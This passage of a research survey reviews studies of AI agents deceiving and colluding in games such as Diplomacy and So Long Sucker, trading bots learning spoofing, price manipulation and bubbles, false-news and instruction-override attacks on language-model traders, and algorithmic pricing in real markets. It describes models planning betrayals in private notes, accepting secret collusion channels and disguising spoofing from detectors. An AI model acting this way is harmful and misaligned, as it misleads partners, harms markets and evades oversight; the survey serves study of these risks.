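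Lies and sincere apologies worked best among the ordinary methods, while appeals to reason, empathy and fairness achieved little. Even lies succeeded only about 11% of the time. In a further test, messages that tried to override the recipient's instructions instead of persuading it produced shifts more than twice as large. This suggests a weakness in how the model handles instructions more than it suggests skilful diplomacy.

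Success meant that a power stopped describing Turkey as an enemy after one round of talks. The researchers did not test whether it also stopped attacking. One small model played every recipient, so other models may respond to different arguments.

Reasoning seems to work better in games between people. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, a language model labelled messages from an online Diplomacy site with eight tactics, including discussing moves, reasoning, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight more often tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20) and reasoning (0.18).

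These links are weak, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. Players who write more use more of every tactic, and a player in a strong position may have more partners to write to. The study therefore can't show that apologies or compliments help a player win territory.

The study also had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write the next message in 1,000 human negotiations. All three differed most persistently from people in how they shared personal thoughts and offered reassurance. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining territory brought the models' style closer to people's, but nobody tested whether this helped the models win.

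### The "alliance bank" in So Long Sucker

Duffy and colleagues studied models from 2025. A January 2026 post, *So Long Sucker: AI Deception, “Alliance Banks,” and Institutional Lying*, covers 162 games of So Long Sucker with somewhat newer models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played against three openly available models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B.

In games with three chips per player, which lasted about 17 turns, GPT-OSS won 67% of the time and Gemini 9%. In games with the usual seven chips, which lasted about 54 turns, Gemini won 90% of the time and GPT-OSS 10%.

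Gemini often proposed an "alliance bank", offering to hold other players' chips for safekeeping and donate them back later. Once it was ahead, it declared the bank closed. It seldom needed to say anything plainly false, because the word "bank" implied that the chips still belonged to the depositors, although the rules let Gemini keep them.

The post concludes that deception grows with a model's ability and the complexity of the game, and that short tests understate the risk. But Gemini's lead in long games could also come from keeping better track of the board. One reader objected that the opponents were weak. The same reader also played against Kimi, which kept making up who held which chips and claimed that players were out when everyone was still in the game.

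Gemini told opponents "You're hallucinating" 36 times, which the post treats as part of a pattern of manipulation. But some opponents did misremember the board, so the accusation may sometimes have been correct.

The models could also write private notes, and the post reports 107 cases in which a note contradicted a public message. In one, a model wrote privately that it would ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, while it told Yellow "I think we can both win". GPT-OSS never used the notes in 146 games. The post takes this as a sign that GPT-OSS made plausible promises without tracking whether they were true, but it could equally have planned without using the notes.

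In the other 16 games, four copies of Gemini played each other. They never mentioned an alliance bank but referred 377 times to a "rotation protocol" for taking turns fairly. Each seat won about a quarter of the games. According to the post, the results suggest that Gemini exploits weak opponents and cooperates with equals.

The change in behaviour is striking, but the even win rates add little evidence, since identical players should win about equally often whether they cooperate or cheat. The games also do not show that Gemini recognised its opponents as equals. A copy of Gemini may have been less willing to hand over its chips, which would have made the bank useless, or quicker to agree to a proposal that it might have made itself.

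Another reader argued that a player must betray others to win this game but need not deceive them. A player could say in advance, "If you do A, I'll betray you with probability X", and win through better bargaining. The rules therefore made some kind of betrayal unavoidable, but using the bank to do it was a choice.

### Whether agents plan to break their word

Private notes seem to make it possible to tell a planned lie from a change of mind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them systematically in six simple games with five players and ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do, without being bound by the announcement.

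In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more in value and pays only $1.20 more, so each diner is better off ordering it whatever the others do.

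When five copies of GPT-5.2 played, 96.7% of their orders differed from what they had announced. They announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Five copies of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke their announcements about as often (98.4%), but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned almost the full $3. An agent that breaks its announcement therefore isn't always taking advantage of the others.

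In the conditions where models most often broke their announcements, they had already stated the intended break in their private plans more than 90% of the time. How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game that rewards matching the group's lowest effort, but did so 61.9% of the time in one where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss. In the second game, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaks.

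In mixed groups, some models earned more than others. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT agents earned $0.82 per round while they earned $2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. Llama would earn these amounts if the others always ordered the expensive dish and it ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Llama tended to follow the others' announcements, but the others did not keep to them. When Llama announced last, it had more announcements to trust and ended up worse off.

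GPT and Claude did not exploit each other. In the first round, both typically announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they announced the expensive dish truthfully, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They still did not cooperate by ordering the cheap dish, and they earned only $2 each.

The design makes planned deception easy to find. The prompt asked each agent what it would do and, separately, what it would say. The software then showed the agent its plan before it made an announcement and again before it acted, which encouraged it to follow through. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action.

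Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, tested how much the protocol matters. They placed GPT-5.4 agents in a settlement where the agents gathered resources and could write whatever they liked. The prompt didn't mention deception or strategy. Even when all the agents shared the same goals, 28.7% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.7% for competing agents. But competing agents also talked less and hoarded more.

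Among agents with shared goals, impulsive deception was about four times as common as planned deception. Among competitors, the ratio was reversed. The second study therefore doesn't overturn the first for competing agents, but it shows planned deception taking a different form. In 61–93% of the rounds with planned deception, the agents withheld information and sent no deceptive message. An agent that has to make an announcement can't stay silent, so it is more likely to carry out its plan by making a false statement.

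Whether silence counts as deception depends partly on how deception is defined. A player that doesn't share its plans has broken no promise, but an ally that relies on being told may suffer as much as it would from a broken promise.

### Promises an agent did not choose

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played the same six games for a single round. This time the researchers assigned the announcements. In a prompt, they told each model which action it had announced and what the others had announced, then asked what it would do. The models departed from their assigned announcements in 56.6% of cases.

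Many of these departures hurt nobody. If two people have both said they will volunteer for a task that needs only one, either can drop out and benefit at no loss to the other. The models made a profitable change in 72.9% of cases where it did no collective harm, compared with 38.4% of cases where it would hurt the group.

For most of the models, the explanations usually gave no sign that the agent recognised it was breaking a promise. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that agents plan their lies, because the agents in this study had no part in making the promise and no stage at which to plan. The promise was a sentence in their prompt, and ignoring it is different from betraying an ally who agreed to a deal. Together, the studies show that there is no single rate at which models lie, even in the same six games.

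### When cheap talk helps

Non-binding messages can also make cooperation easier. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play four kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, for ten rounds. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each agent sent one sentence before every move.

Without messages, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss, so many were systematically alternating. With messages, the rate fell to 18.9%. Joint cooperation became more common in all four games, and average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round on a scale from 0 to 5.

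Of the four models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 account for most of the change. Without messages, they switched in more than 90% of rounds, often in step with their partners, so both players cooperated in one round and both defected in the next. Messages mostly stopped this alternation. Gemma 2 and Falcon 3 did not alternate this way even without messages, and their switching fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

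The result doesn't show that larger models would benefit as much. A two-player game also leaves out the main threat to an alliance, a third player with a better offer.

### What the games say about motives

These experiments show that language models can form alliances, hide conflicting aims and turn on partners without special training. More recent models do so in other settings too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and found that they signalled intentions they did not mean to act on. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, November 2026) describes models carrying out joint schemes in Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret evil team hides among the other players. Because the game assigns the teams, it tests whether models can deceive together, not whether they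 would desert an ally.

It is much harder to tell why a model betrays. In most of these games, agents are told that only one player can win or that they should maximise their own result. In *Cooperate to Compete*, the negotiation tool is even named "collude" in the prompt. An agent that breaks a deal under such instructions may be doing what a human player would do, and what its designer asked for. Early accounts of models playing Diplomacy nevertheless tended to describe the models' personalities. The publication Every reported in June 2025 that o3 schemed while Claude often chose peace over victory. Such descriptions can be accurate for one setting but predict little about another, as the large differences between Shi and colleagues' games show.

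O'Neill and colleagues worry that a harmless-looking game is enough to draw out deception that a model would refuse if asked directly. Their experiment complicates this, because the agents deceived when the prompt asked them to. A model may accept such a request because it is part of a game, which would be a reason to test the same model outside a game before judging its honesty.

Researchers can learn more about motives by keeping the opportunity the same and changing how the prompt describes it. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered players in a bluffing game a secret channel to one partner, or secret advice for the pair. Players were told that this was unfair to the others, and refusing carried no penalty. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time.

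Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the advice about half the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time. So a model that refuses can be responding to the word "unfair" more than to the harm. Claude also turned down two other tools described as fair and open to everyone, so its original refusals may have had little to do with fairness.

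Zeng and Rudzicz also removed the instruction to maximise survival and points. GPT-4.1 still accepted the secret channel every time, but its acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, which suggests that it had mostly been following that instruction.

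## Market manipulation by and against trading bots

Market manipulation means trading or sending messages to move a price or mislead others, and profiting from their reaction. The agents in *Cooperate to Compete* deceived their rivals far more often when the prompt told them to. A trading bot's designer usually just tells it to make money, and the bot learns which actions are profitable. Because manipulation can be profitable, a bot might learn it without being told to.

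### How spoofing works

On most exchanges, traders can see the order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Many waiting buy orders suggest that the price will rise. A spoofer who owns shares fakes demand by placing large buy orders slightly below the highest current bid. Other traders raise their bids in response. The spoofer sells the shares at the higher price and cancels the buy orders.

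Honest traders also cancel orders often, so US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. A bot that learns by trial and error may produce the same sequence of orders as a spoofer without that intent.

An early learning model in *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) gave a simulated trader ready-made manipulative actions, so it can show when spoofing is profitable but not whether a bot would learn to spoof on its own. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) gave a Q-learning agent only ordinary actions. The agent could buy immediately, place a waiting buy order, refresh or cancel its waiting orders, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange.

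The simulated market had 1,000 traders that ignored the order book and ten fast traders that used it to predict prices. After ten simulated days of training, the agent was spoofing the fast traders, and it typically earned more than spoofing programs Byrd had written by hand. Its reward did not favour spoofing over any other source of profit. However, the agent had only six moves to combine, and Byrd had already checked that they made spoofing possible and profitable. A bot with thousands of possible orders would have more trouble discovering how to spoof.

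### A training signal against spoofing

Before testing the learning agent, Byrd had trained a detector on the orders of a hand-written spoofer. It looks at a trader's last 20 orders and cancellations and gives a score from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). One way to discourage spoofing is to use this score to shrink the agent's reward for a profitable sale:

reward = profit × (1 − detector score)

A profit of $100 with a score of 0.8 then counts as only $20. The other method makes the agent less likely to choose any move that would raise its score. The table shows average daily results.

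| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Result for the fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to place waiting orders | 0.00 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Free to use all moves | 0.76 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reward reduced by the score | 0.07 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Suspicious moves made less likely | 0.04 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Both methods cut the score by more than 90% and left the agent with about a third of its profit. They also removed its rare but enormous losses, which probably occurred when someone accepted one of its fake orders.

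But a low score doesn't prove that the spoofing stopped. The guided agents still earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not place waiting orders, and the fast traders still lost almost 50 times as much. Some of this profit may come from legitimate uses of waiting orders, and some from a kind of spoofing that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that the method can discourage only behaviour that the detector recognises. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another simulation in which a model learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market making.

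The fast traders in Byrd's market followed fixed rules, so they kept relying on the order book even as they lost money. Real traders who lost this much would probably change their methods, which would make spoofing less profitable.

### Profit from uneven price impact

A bot can also manipulate a price with orders it intends to carry out. Suppose it buys eight units one at a time, then sells them in two blocks of four. Each order moves the price for everyone who trades afterwards. The bot also pays a trading cost on each order equal to half the square of the order size, which is 50 cents for one unit and $8 for four.

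Each purchase raises the price by $1, so the first unit costs the starting price and the eighth costs $7 more. In total, the bot pays $28 more than eight units would cost at the starting price, plus $4 in trading costs. It sells the first block at $8 above the starting price. The price of the second block depends on how far the first sale pushes the price down. The price falls by $4 if impact is proportional to order size, but by only $2 if impact grows with the square root of order size.

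| Cash relative to the starting price | Proportional impact | Square-root impact |
|---|---|---|
| Buying eight single units | −$32 | −$32 |
| Selling the first block of four | +$24 | +$24 |
| Selling the second block of four | +$8 | +$16 |
| Result | $0 | +$8 |

The bot earns nothing on any round trip under proportional impact and this trading cost, however it divides its orders. With square-root impact, small purchases push the price up more per unit than large sales push it down, so the bot earns $8 without knowing anything about the asset's value and leaves the price $4 higher than at the start.

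Kyle's model assumes that a trade's price impact is proportional to its size. But *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) cites a large body of research showing that larger individual trades in real markets have less impact per unit. Profitable round trips may therefore exist, and the paper tests whether a trader could find them in noisy data.

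In the simulated market, doubling an order raised its price impact by only 7%. A model-based trader had the correct formula for price impact, estimated its parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated trades, and calculated the best plan. A learning agent had no formula and trained on 500 round trips of 21 steps each, with only its holdings, the time and the price as inputs. The table shows the average profit per round trip in later tests, in units of 0.0001.

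| Volatility | Learning agent | Model-based, 500 trades | Model-based, 5,000 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.0020) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| Medium (0.0030) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| High (0.0168) | 11, within the margin of error | −5,942 | −4,082 |

At medium volatility, the learning agent made a small but statistically significant profit and beat the model-based trader, even when that trader had ten times as much data. At low volatility, the model-based trader won, but only with the larger sample. With 500 trades, its estimates were so inaccurate that it lost money at every volatility level.

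At high volatility, no method made a statistically significant profit. Even a trader who knew the formula and all its numbers did not do so in 1,000 tests. The reported figures suggest that this trader would need about 13,000 round trips to tell the profit from luck. This matters because Tsaknaki and colleagues based the high level on Microsoft's share price, while the two levels at which the agent succeeded are less than a fifth as volatile.

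It is also unclear how much the agent discovered for itself. It learned to buy in the first 20 steps, and the rules then forced it to sell everything in the last step. The reward formula favours buying at each step regardless of what happens later, and when the researchers reversed a sign in the formula, the agent sold first instead. Steady trading in one direction followed by a forced reversal is profitable in this market, so the agent may have needed little insight into price impact.

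### Bubbles that bots build together

Several bots that coordinate can move a price further than one can. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, whose earlier bots learned to restrain their trading together, have since simulated bots that plan ahead. These bots anticipate how their current trades will affect later opportunities, while basic Q-learning bots only react to past results.

In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), the planning bots learned to profit at the expense of momentum traders, who buy because the price has risen. After good news about an asset, the bots buy more than the news justifies, and the momentum traders follow. The bots then sell until the price returns to the asset's true value. After bad news, they can do the same in reverse.

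Such a plan is harder to sustain than a high price. Colluding sellers face much the same choice in every round, but a bubble changes the bots' incentives as it grows. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two obstacles:

- Once a large bubble has formed, the joint plan stops being in each bot's own interest. A bot that sells before the others gets a better price.
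- If no large bubble forms, the others have no effective way to punish a bot that departs from the plan.

The bots overcame both obstacles without communicating, by learning what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. These resemble the triggers from the earlier study, in which an unusually large price movement made the other bots trade aggressively. Goldstein says that sustaining a bubble is a more complex behaviour, so it takes more than such a trigger.

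The bots settled on creating bubbles when momentum trading was strong. Momentum traders in the model follow prices by assumption. Real ones might stop if they noticed that they kept buying near the peak, and the bots would then have nobody to sell to at inflated prices.

### Simulated speculative attacks

Bots can also bring a price down together without misleading anyone. *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) simulates speculative attacks, such as bets against a currency whose exchange rate a government has promised to hold. Two traders decide at the same time whether to attack. An attack costs 18, and a successful one pays a prize that grows with the pressure on the currency. If the prize is below 100, an attack succeeds only if both traders join.

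For prizes between 18 and 100, there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both traders attack and one in which neither does. A trader who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold back expects half the prize from attacking, so attacking is profitable on average if the prize is above 36.

Pairs of Q-learning bots behaved almost exactly this way, although they started with no information about the payoffs or each other. When the prize stayed the same across rounds, they almost always ended up attacking together if it was well above 36 and rarely did if it was below. In a comparable experiment that Yang cites, people attacked together only about 12% of the time.

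The bots' early experiments may explain the threshold. Each bot picks at random at first, so it attacks half the time, and 36 is the break-even point when bots attack at that rate. The result also depends on the settings, because the bots settled on the safe option and rarely attacked when experimentation ended very quickly.

In another version, the prize changed every round and each bot saw only a noisy estimate of it. When the estimates were poor, the bots attacked less often than theory predicts and missed profitable attacks, but they still attacked more often than people do. More accurate private estimates raised the minimum prize at which they attacked, so Yang suggests that better information could make crises caused by bots less likely. However, the bots could learn to coordinate on signals unrelated to the prize, so more information isn't always stabilising.

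### Influencing other traders through social media

Trading bots may also be able to publish text. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a learning agent trade while a language model wrote social media posts for it. The agent chose a number from −1 to 1 that set how negative or positive the next post would be. It was rewarded only for increasing its portfolio's value and had no information about what the number did. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood.

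The agent and the other trader operated in a simulation that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund. When the agent could post, its average daily profit rose by about 50%, from $533 to $803. The other trader's average loss grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the other trader through its posts.

The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it look. The other trader's loss grew by only about $2.50 a day, while the agent gained $270, so most of the extra profit must have come from trading against the replayed orders, which could not react to anything. Profits also varied so much that, if the 180 trials in each condition were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. The agent was also tested on the same hour of trading it had trained on. In an earlier test without posts, its average profit in a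 new period was $20.

The experiment shows how a bot could learn to manipulate sentiment, but not that the manipulation would be profitable in a new market. The trader that read the posts couldn't learn to ignore a misleading source, and Byrd suggests replacing it with one that can.

### False news and language-model traders

Language-model agents make trading decisions partly by reading news, which exposes them to manipulation by anyone who can publish text. People who aren't professional traders now use these agents too. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the broker Robinhood began a trial in 2026 that lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts.

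Wang and Saxena tested about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, mostly with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Planted text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed 14% of its decisions on average, while planted fake news changed 62%. The agent had a clear trading goal and rarely abandoned it, but acting on news was part of that goal.

A changed decision could be a different order size or a switch between buying, selling and holding, so the 62% is not the share of decisions that were reversed. A trader should respond to a true report of the same event, so the agent's weakness is that it acted without establishing whether the report was true.

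Using more capable models solved only part of the problem. GPT-4o completely resisted some types of false information, but false factual claims changed its decisions 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. Splitting the work among several agents helped only in some arrangements. The false news succeeded 74% of the time when the agents debated as equals, but only 9% when they passed their analyses to a central decision-maker.

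Other tests give very different figures. Wang and Saxena cite one test on Bitcoin data in which attacks succeeded 27% of the time, and another in which tampered headlines lowered annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points. The studies use different agents and define success differently, so there is no general rate at which false news misleads language-model traders.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of false news on trading profits by replaying a month of prices for about 100 US stocks. An agent that could freely choose its tools and next steps gained 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with coordinated false news. An agent with a fixed sequence of steps gained 5.8% with false news, and its portfolio's value was much steadier.

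Yan and colleagues say the fixed sequence partly contained the damage, but that agent also held more cash, which makes any portfolio steadier. It had only 27% of its money invested on average, compared with 69% for the flexible agent. They report no result for the fixed agent without false news, so its loss from the deception is unknown. The replay covered one month and left out trading fees.

One false story could endanger the wider market by pushing many agents into the same trade. Research on whether language models follow the crowd is mixed. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which similar prompts led to similar trades, but also Federal Reserve experiments in which language models copied others less than people did. Even agents that ignore each other could cause a crash by selling at the same moment if they use similar models and read the same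 story.

### From simulated markets to real ones

No bot manipulated a live market in any of these tests. Goldstein argues that simulations of AI traders are still quite credible evidence about real markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory, but the algorithms "do not know the difference".

This answers only part of the objection, because what an algorithm learns depends on the other traders, the noise and the opportunities it meets, even though it may well follow the same learning rule in both places. Byrd's spoofing agent faced victims who never adapted. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent made a reliable profit only when volatility was far below the level they took from a real share. Wang and Saxena measured how agents' decisions changed but did not model how the resulting trades would affect prices.

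A real market can also be easier to manipulate than a simulated one, because a bot there may have more data, more ways to trade and more people to mislead. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, according to Wang and Saxena.

Researchers can't easily settle the matter with market data. Public order records are anonymous, so Byrd had to use a simulation to link a sequence of orders to one trader. Goldstein says that no available data show which traders use which algorithms. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' language-model agents in a live market.

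## What has been observed in real markets

Firms rarely announce that a bot now sets their prices, so economists usually have to infer it from the prices. This was unusually easy in 2011, when two Amazon sellers offered the same book about flies. One always charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other always charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 price would exceed $23 million after 52 rounds. The book's actual price reached almost $24 million.

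Most pricing software responds to costs, demand and several competitors, so if prices rise after a firm adopts it, the software may not be the reason.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study pricing software that became widely available to stations in 2017.

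The records don't show who bought the software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two members of the research team (Clark and Ershov, 2023), describes how the team looked for sudden changes in four habits: how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, how strongly its prices followed crude oil prices, and how strongly they followed local weather. For each habit, a statistical test picked the week with the clearest break. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017.

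A manager may buy software because local business is changing, and that change would affect profits even without the software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a subsidy from headquarters may lead a station to adopt for reasons unrelated to its own neighbourhood. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%.

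The increase depended on local competition. Stations without a local rival gained much less, and in the 2021 working paper their margins did not change significantly. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, in which case they rose by almost 40%. In the working paper, the increase in two-station markets was 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre.

Undercutting is less profitable when a rival responds quickly, which may explain why every station needs the software. If only one station has it, that station can still profit by undercutting its slower neighbour, even though the neighbour gains little by cutting prices.

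The stations' behaviour fits this explanation. In the working paper, Assad and colleagues found that once both stations had adopted the software, each was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Margins started to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software, which the researchers attribute to the software learning not to compete.

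A station that changed its price ten times a day would make only 3,650 changes in a year, while the Q-learning bots simulated by Calvano and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Commercial programs train on historical data first, so they may need less experience in the live market. The year-long delay is therefore compatible with learning, but it doesn't show that the stations' software learned in the same way as the simulated bots.

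The researchers' method of identifying adopters also weakens some of the evidence. They used response speed as one of the criteria, which partly explains why adopters respond faster. This selection effect can't explain why the stations reacted differently to price cuts and price rises. The method could also mistake a brand that changed its pricing policy nationwide for one that had bought software. Better demand forecasts are a less likely explanation for the higher margins, because they should help stations without rivals too.

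Nobody outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations use the same program. If they do, one supplier might be coordinating their prices; otherwise, separate programs may have learned to avoid a price war. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities survey the stations to find out.

### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports that fixed pricing rules remain far more common in e-commerce than learning algorithms. Leon Musolff studied such rules in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*.

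A seller typically chooses how far to undercut the cheapest competitor and sets a minimum price. Once the price reaches that minimum, an undercutting rule keeps it there, while a resetting rule raises it back to a high level, which the seller hopes competitors will follow.

Suppose a product costs nothing to supply and, at a price of p dollars, customers buy 20 − p units from the cheaper of two sellers, A and B. A monopolist would charge $10. The sellers take turns changing their prices. Each undercuts the other by $1, except that A raises its price to $16 whenever its next cut would bring its price down to $4.

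After A jumps to $16, B charges $15, A charges $14, and so on until B charges $5. A then jumps back to $16, and B makes one more sale at $5 before the cycle starts again. The price customers face averages $9.58 over the 12 turns of a cycle, close to the monopoly price. B earns $605 and A earns $460, because A gives up a sale each time it goes back to $16. As with the Gemini agents in Lee's experiment, the seller that keeps the price up earns less than the one that follows.

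Musolff found that Amazon sellers that started using repricing software cut their own prices by about 17%, and the market price fell by about 10%. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors where a seller adopted a resetting rule, prices eventually rose by 11.4%. If the market price fell and then rose by these amounts in the same market, it would end up about where it started.

Sellers choose when to adopt a rule, so a change in prices afterward could be due to whatever prompted them to adopt it. A better test comes from scheduled resets that the repricing company's system skipped because it was overloaded, mostly by activity on unrelated products. Competitors charged about 1.2% more on days when a reset went ahead than on days when the system skipped it. Resets therefore seem to raise competitors' prices at least slightly.

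Price cycles were still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller that used repricing software. Musolff's model suggests that these cycles could become much more common, with average prices near the monopoly level, if the available rules stay the same. This could happen without any learning by the software, as long as sellers picked the more profitable setting.

### When coordination lowers prices

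Bots that set prices and buy advertising may coordinate in a way that benefits customers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated two Q-learning sellers that set a price and bid for the top spot in search results. Many shoppers look only at the first few products, so competing sellers bid a lot for that spot and pass the cost on to customers. The bots learned to bid less. When comparing products took shoppers enough effort, the savings on advertising outweighed the effect of weaker price competition, and prices fell below the competitive level.

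The researchers then collected Amazon data on about 2 million products from more than 2,000 search terms. They inferred algorithm use from how sellers' prices moved together, and the difficulty of searching from how sales changed with a product's position on the page. Prices were lower where algorithm use and search difficulty were both high, as the simulation predicts.

This pattern is weaker evidence than the skipped resets, because sellers' prices can move together when their costs do, and product categories differ in many other ways. It also doesn't establish that real sellers' bots had learned to hold back on advertising. Still, it shows why a finding about petrol, where stations can't bid to appear first, may not carry over to an online marketplace.

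### Apartment rents in the United States

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, had better information on who used which pricing software. They searched old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to find out when apartment management companies adopted it. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used pricing software, and nearly all of those used YieldStar or LRO. RealPage owned YieldStar and bought LRO in December 2017.

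Software can raise rents simply by helping landlords respond faster to demand. It can also recommend rents that maximise the joint profit of everyone who uses it. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Adopters' rents and occupancy | Faster response | Coordination | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a recession, compared with non-adopters | lower rents, fuller buildings | higher rents, emptier buildings | lower rents, fuller buildings |
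| In a recovery, compared with non-adopters | higher rents, emptier buildings | higher rents, emptier buildings | higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Where more neighbours use the same program | rents and occupancy move together | higher rents, emptier buildings | higher rents, emptier buildings |

The recession result is strong evidence that the software made rents more responsive. The result in the last row also suggests coordination, but it could appear if landlords' costs rose most in the neighbourhoods where the software was popular.

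To separate these explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. They then calculated what each landlord's costs must have been for the observed rents to be the most profitable, first assuming that landlords maximise their own profit, and then assuming that users of the same program maximise their joint profit. Under the right assumption, the unexplained part of costs should be unrelated to market features that affect only markups.

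Before the 2017 takeover, the assumption that landlords maximized joint profit fitted the data better for both programs. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs, and the result for the merged company was inconclusive. They estimate that coordination added an average of $25 to the monthly rent of an apartment in 2019. For the 4.2 million apartments they count nationwide, that is about $1.3 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion.

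The test shows only which of two models fits better, and both may be wrong. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), examines one alternative, in which landlords who pool their data learn more about demand. This can change the rents they choose even without collusion.

The rental study fits den Boer and colleagues' argument that rivals' bots need a lot in common before they can collude, since the coordination didn't extend across different programs. But it doesn't confirm that bots learn to punish each other, because a supplier that advises many landlords could recommend high rents to all of them without any bot learning about a rival.

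### The flash crash of 2010

In financial markets, bots have affected each other most visibly during the crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. The CFTC's web page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates their joint findings to 30 September.

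Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official sequence. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. In New York time, the main events were:

- 2:32 pm: In a nervous market with few waiting orders, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to account for 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
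- 2:32 to 2:45 pm: The program sells about 35,000 contracts. High-speed traders and others buy them at first. Some buyers sell related shares and funds at the same time, which spreads the fall to the stock market.
- 2:45:28 pm: Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, less than 1% of the amount that morning. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilises and begins to recover.
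- 2:40 to 3:00 pm: Many individual shares and funds keep falling. More than 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.
- 3:08 pm: The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price, and so are most shares.

The program sold in proportion to trading volume, so other bots could affect how fast it sold. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises and the program sells faster, even though no new buyers have arrived. If it sold 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes at exactly 9% of volume, total volume in that time would have been about 390,000 contracts.

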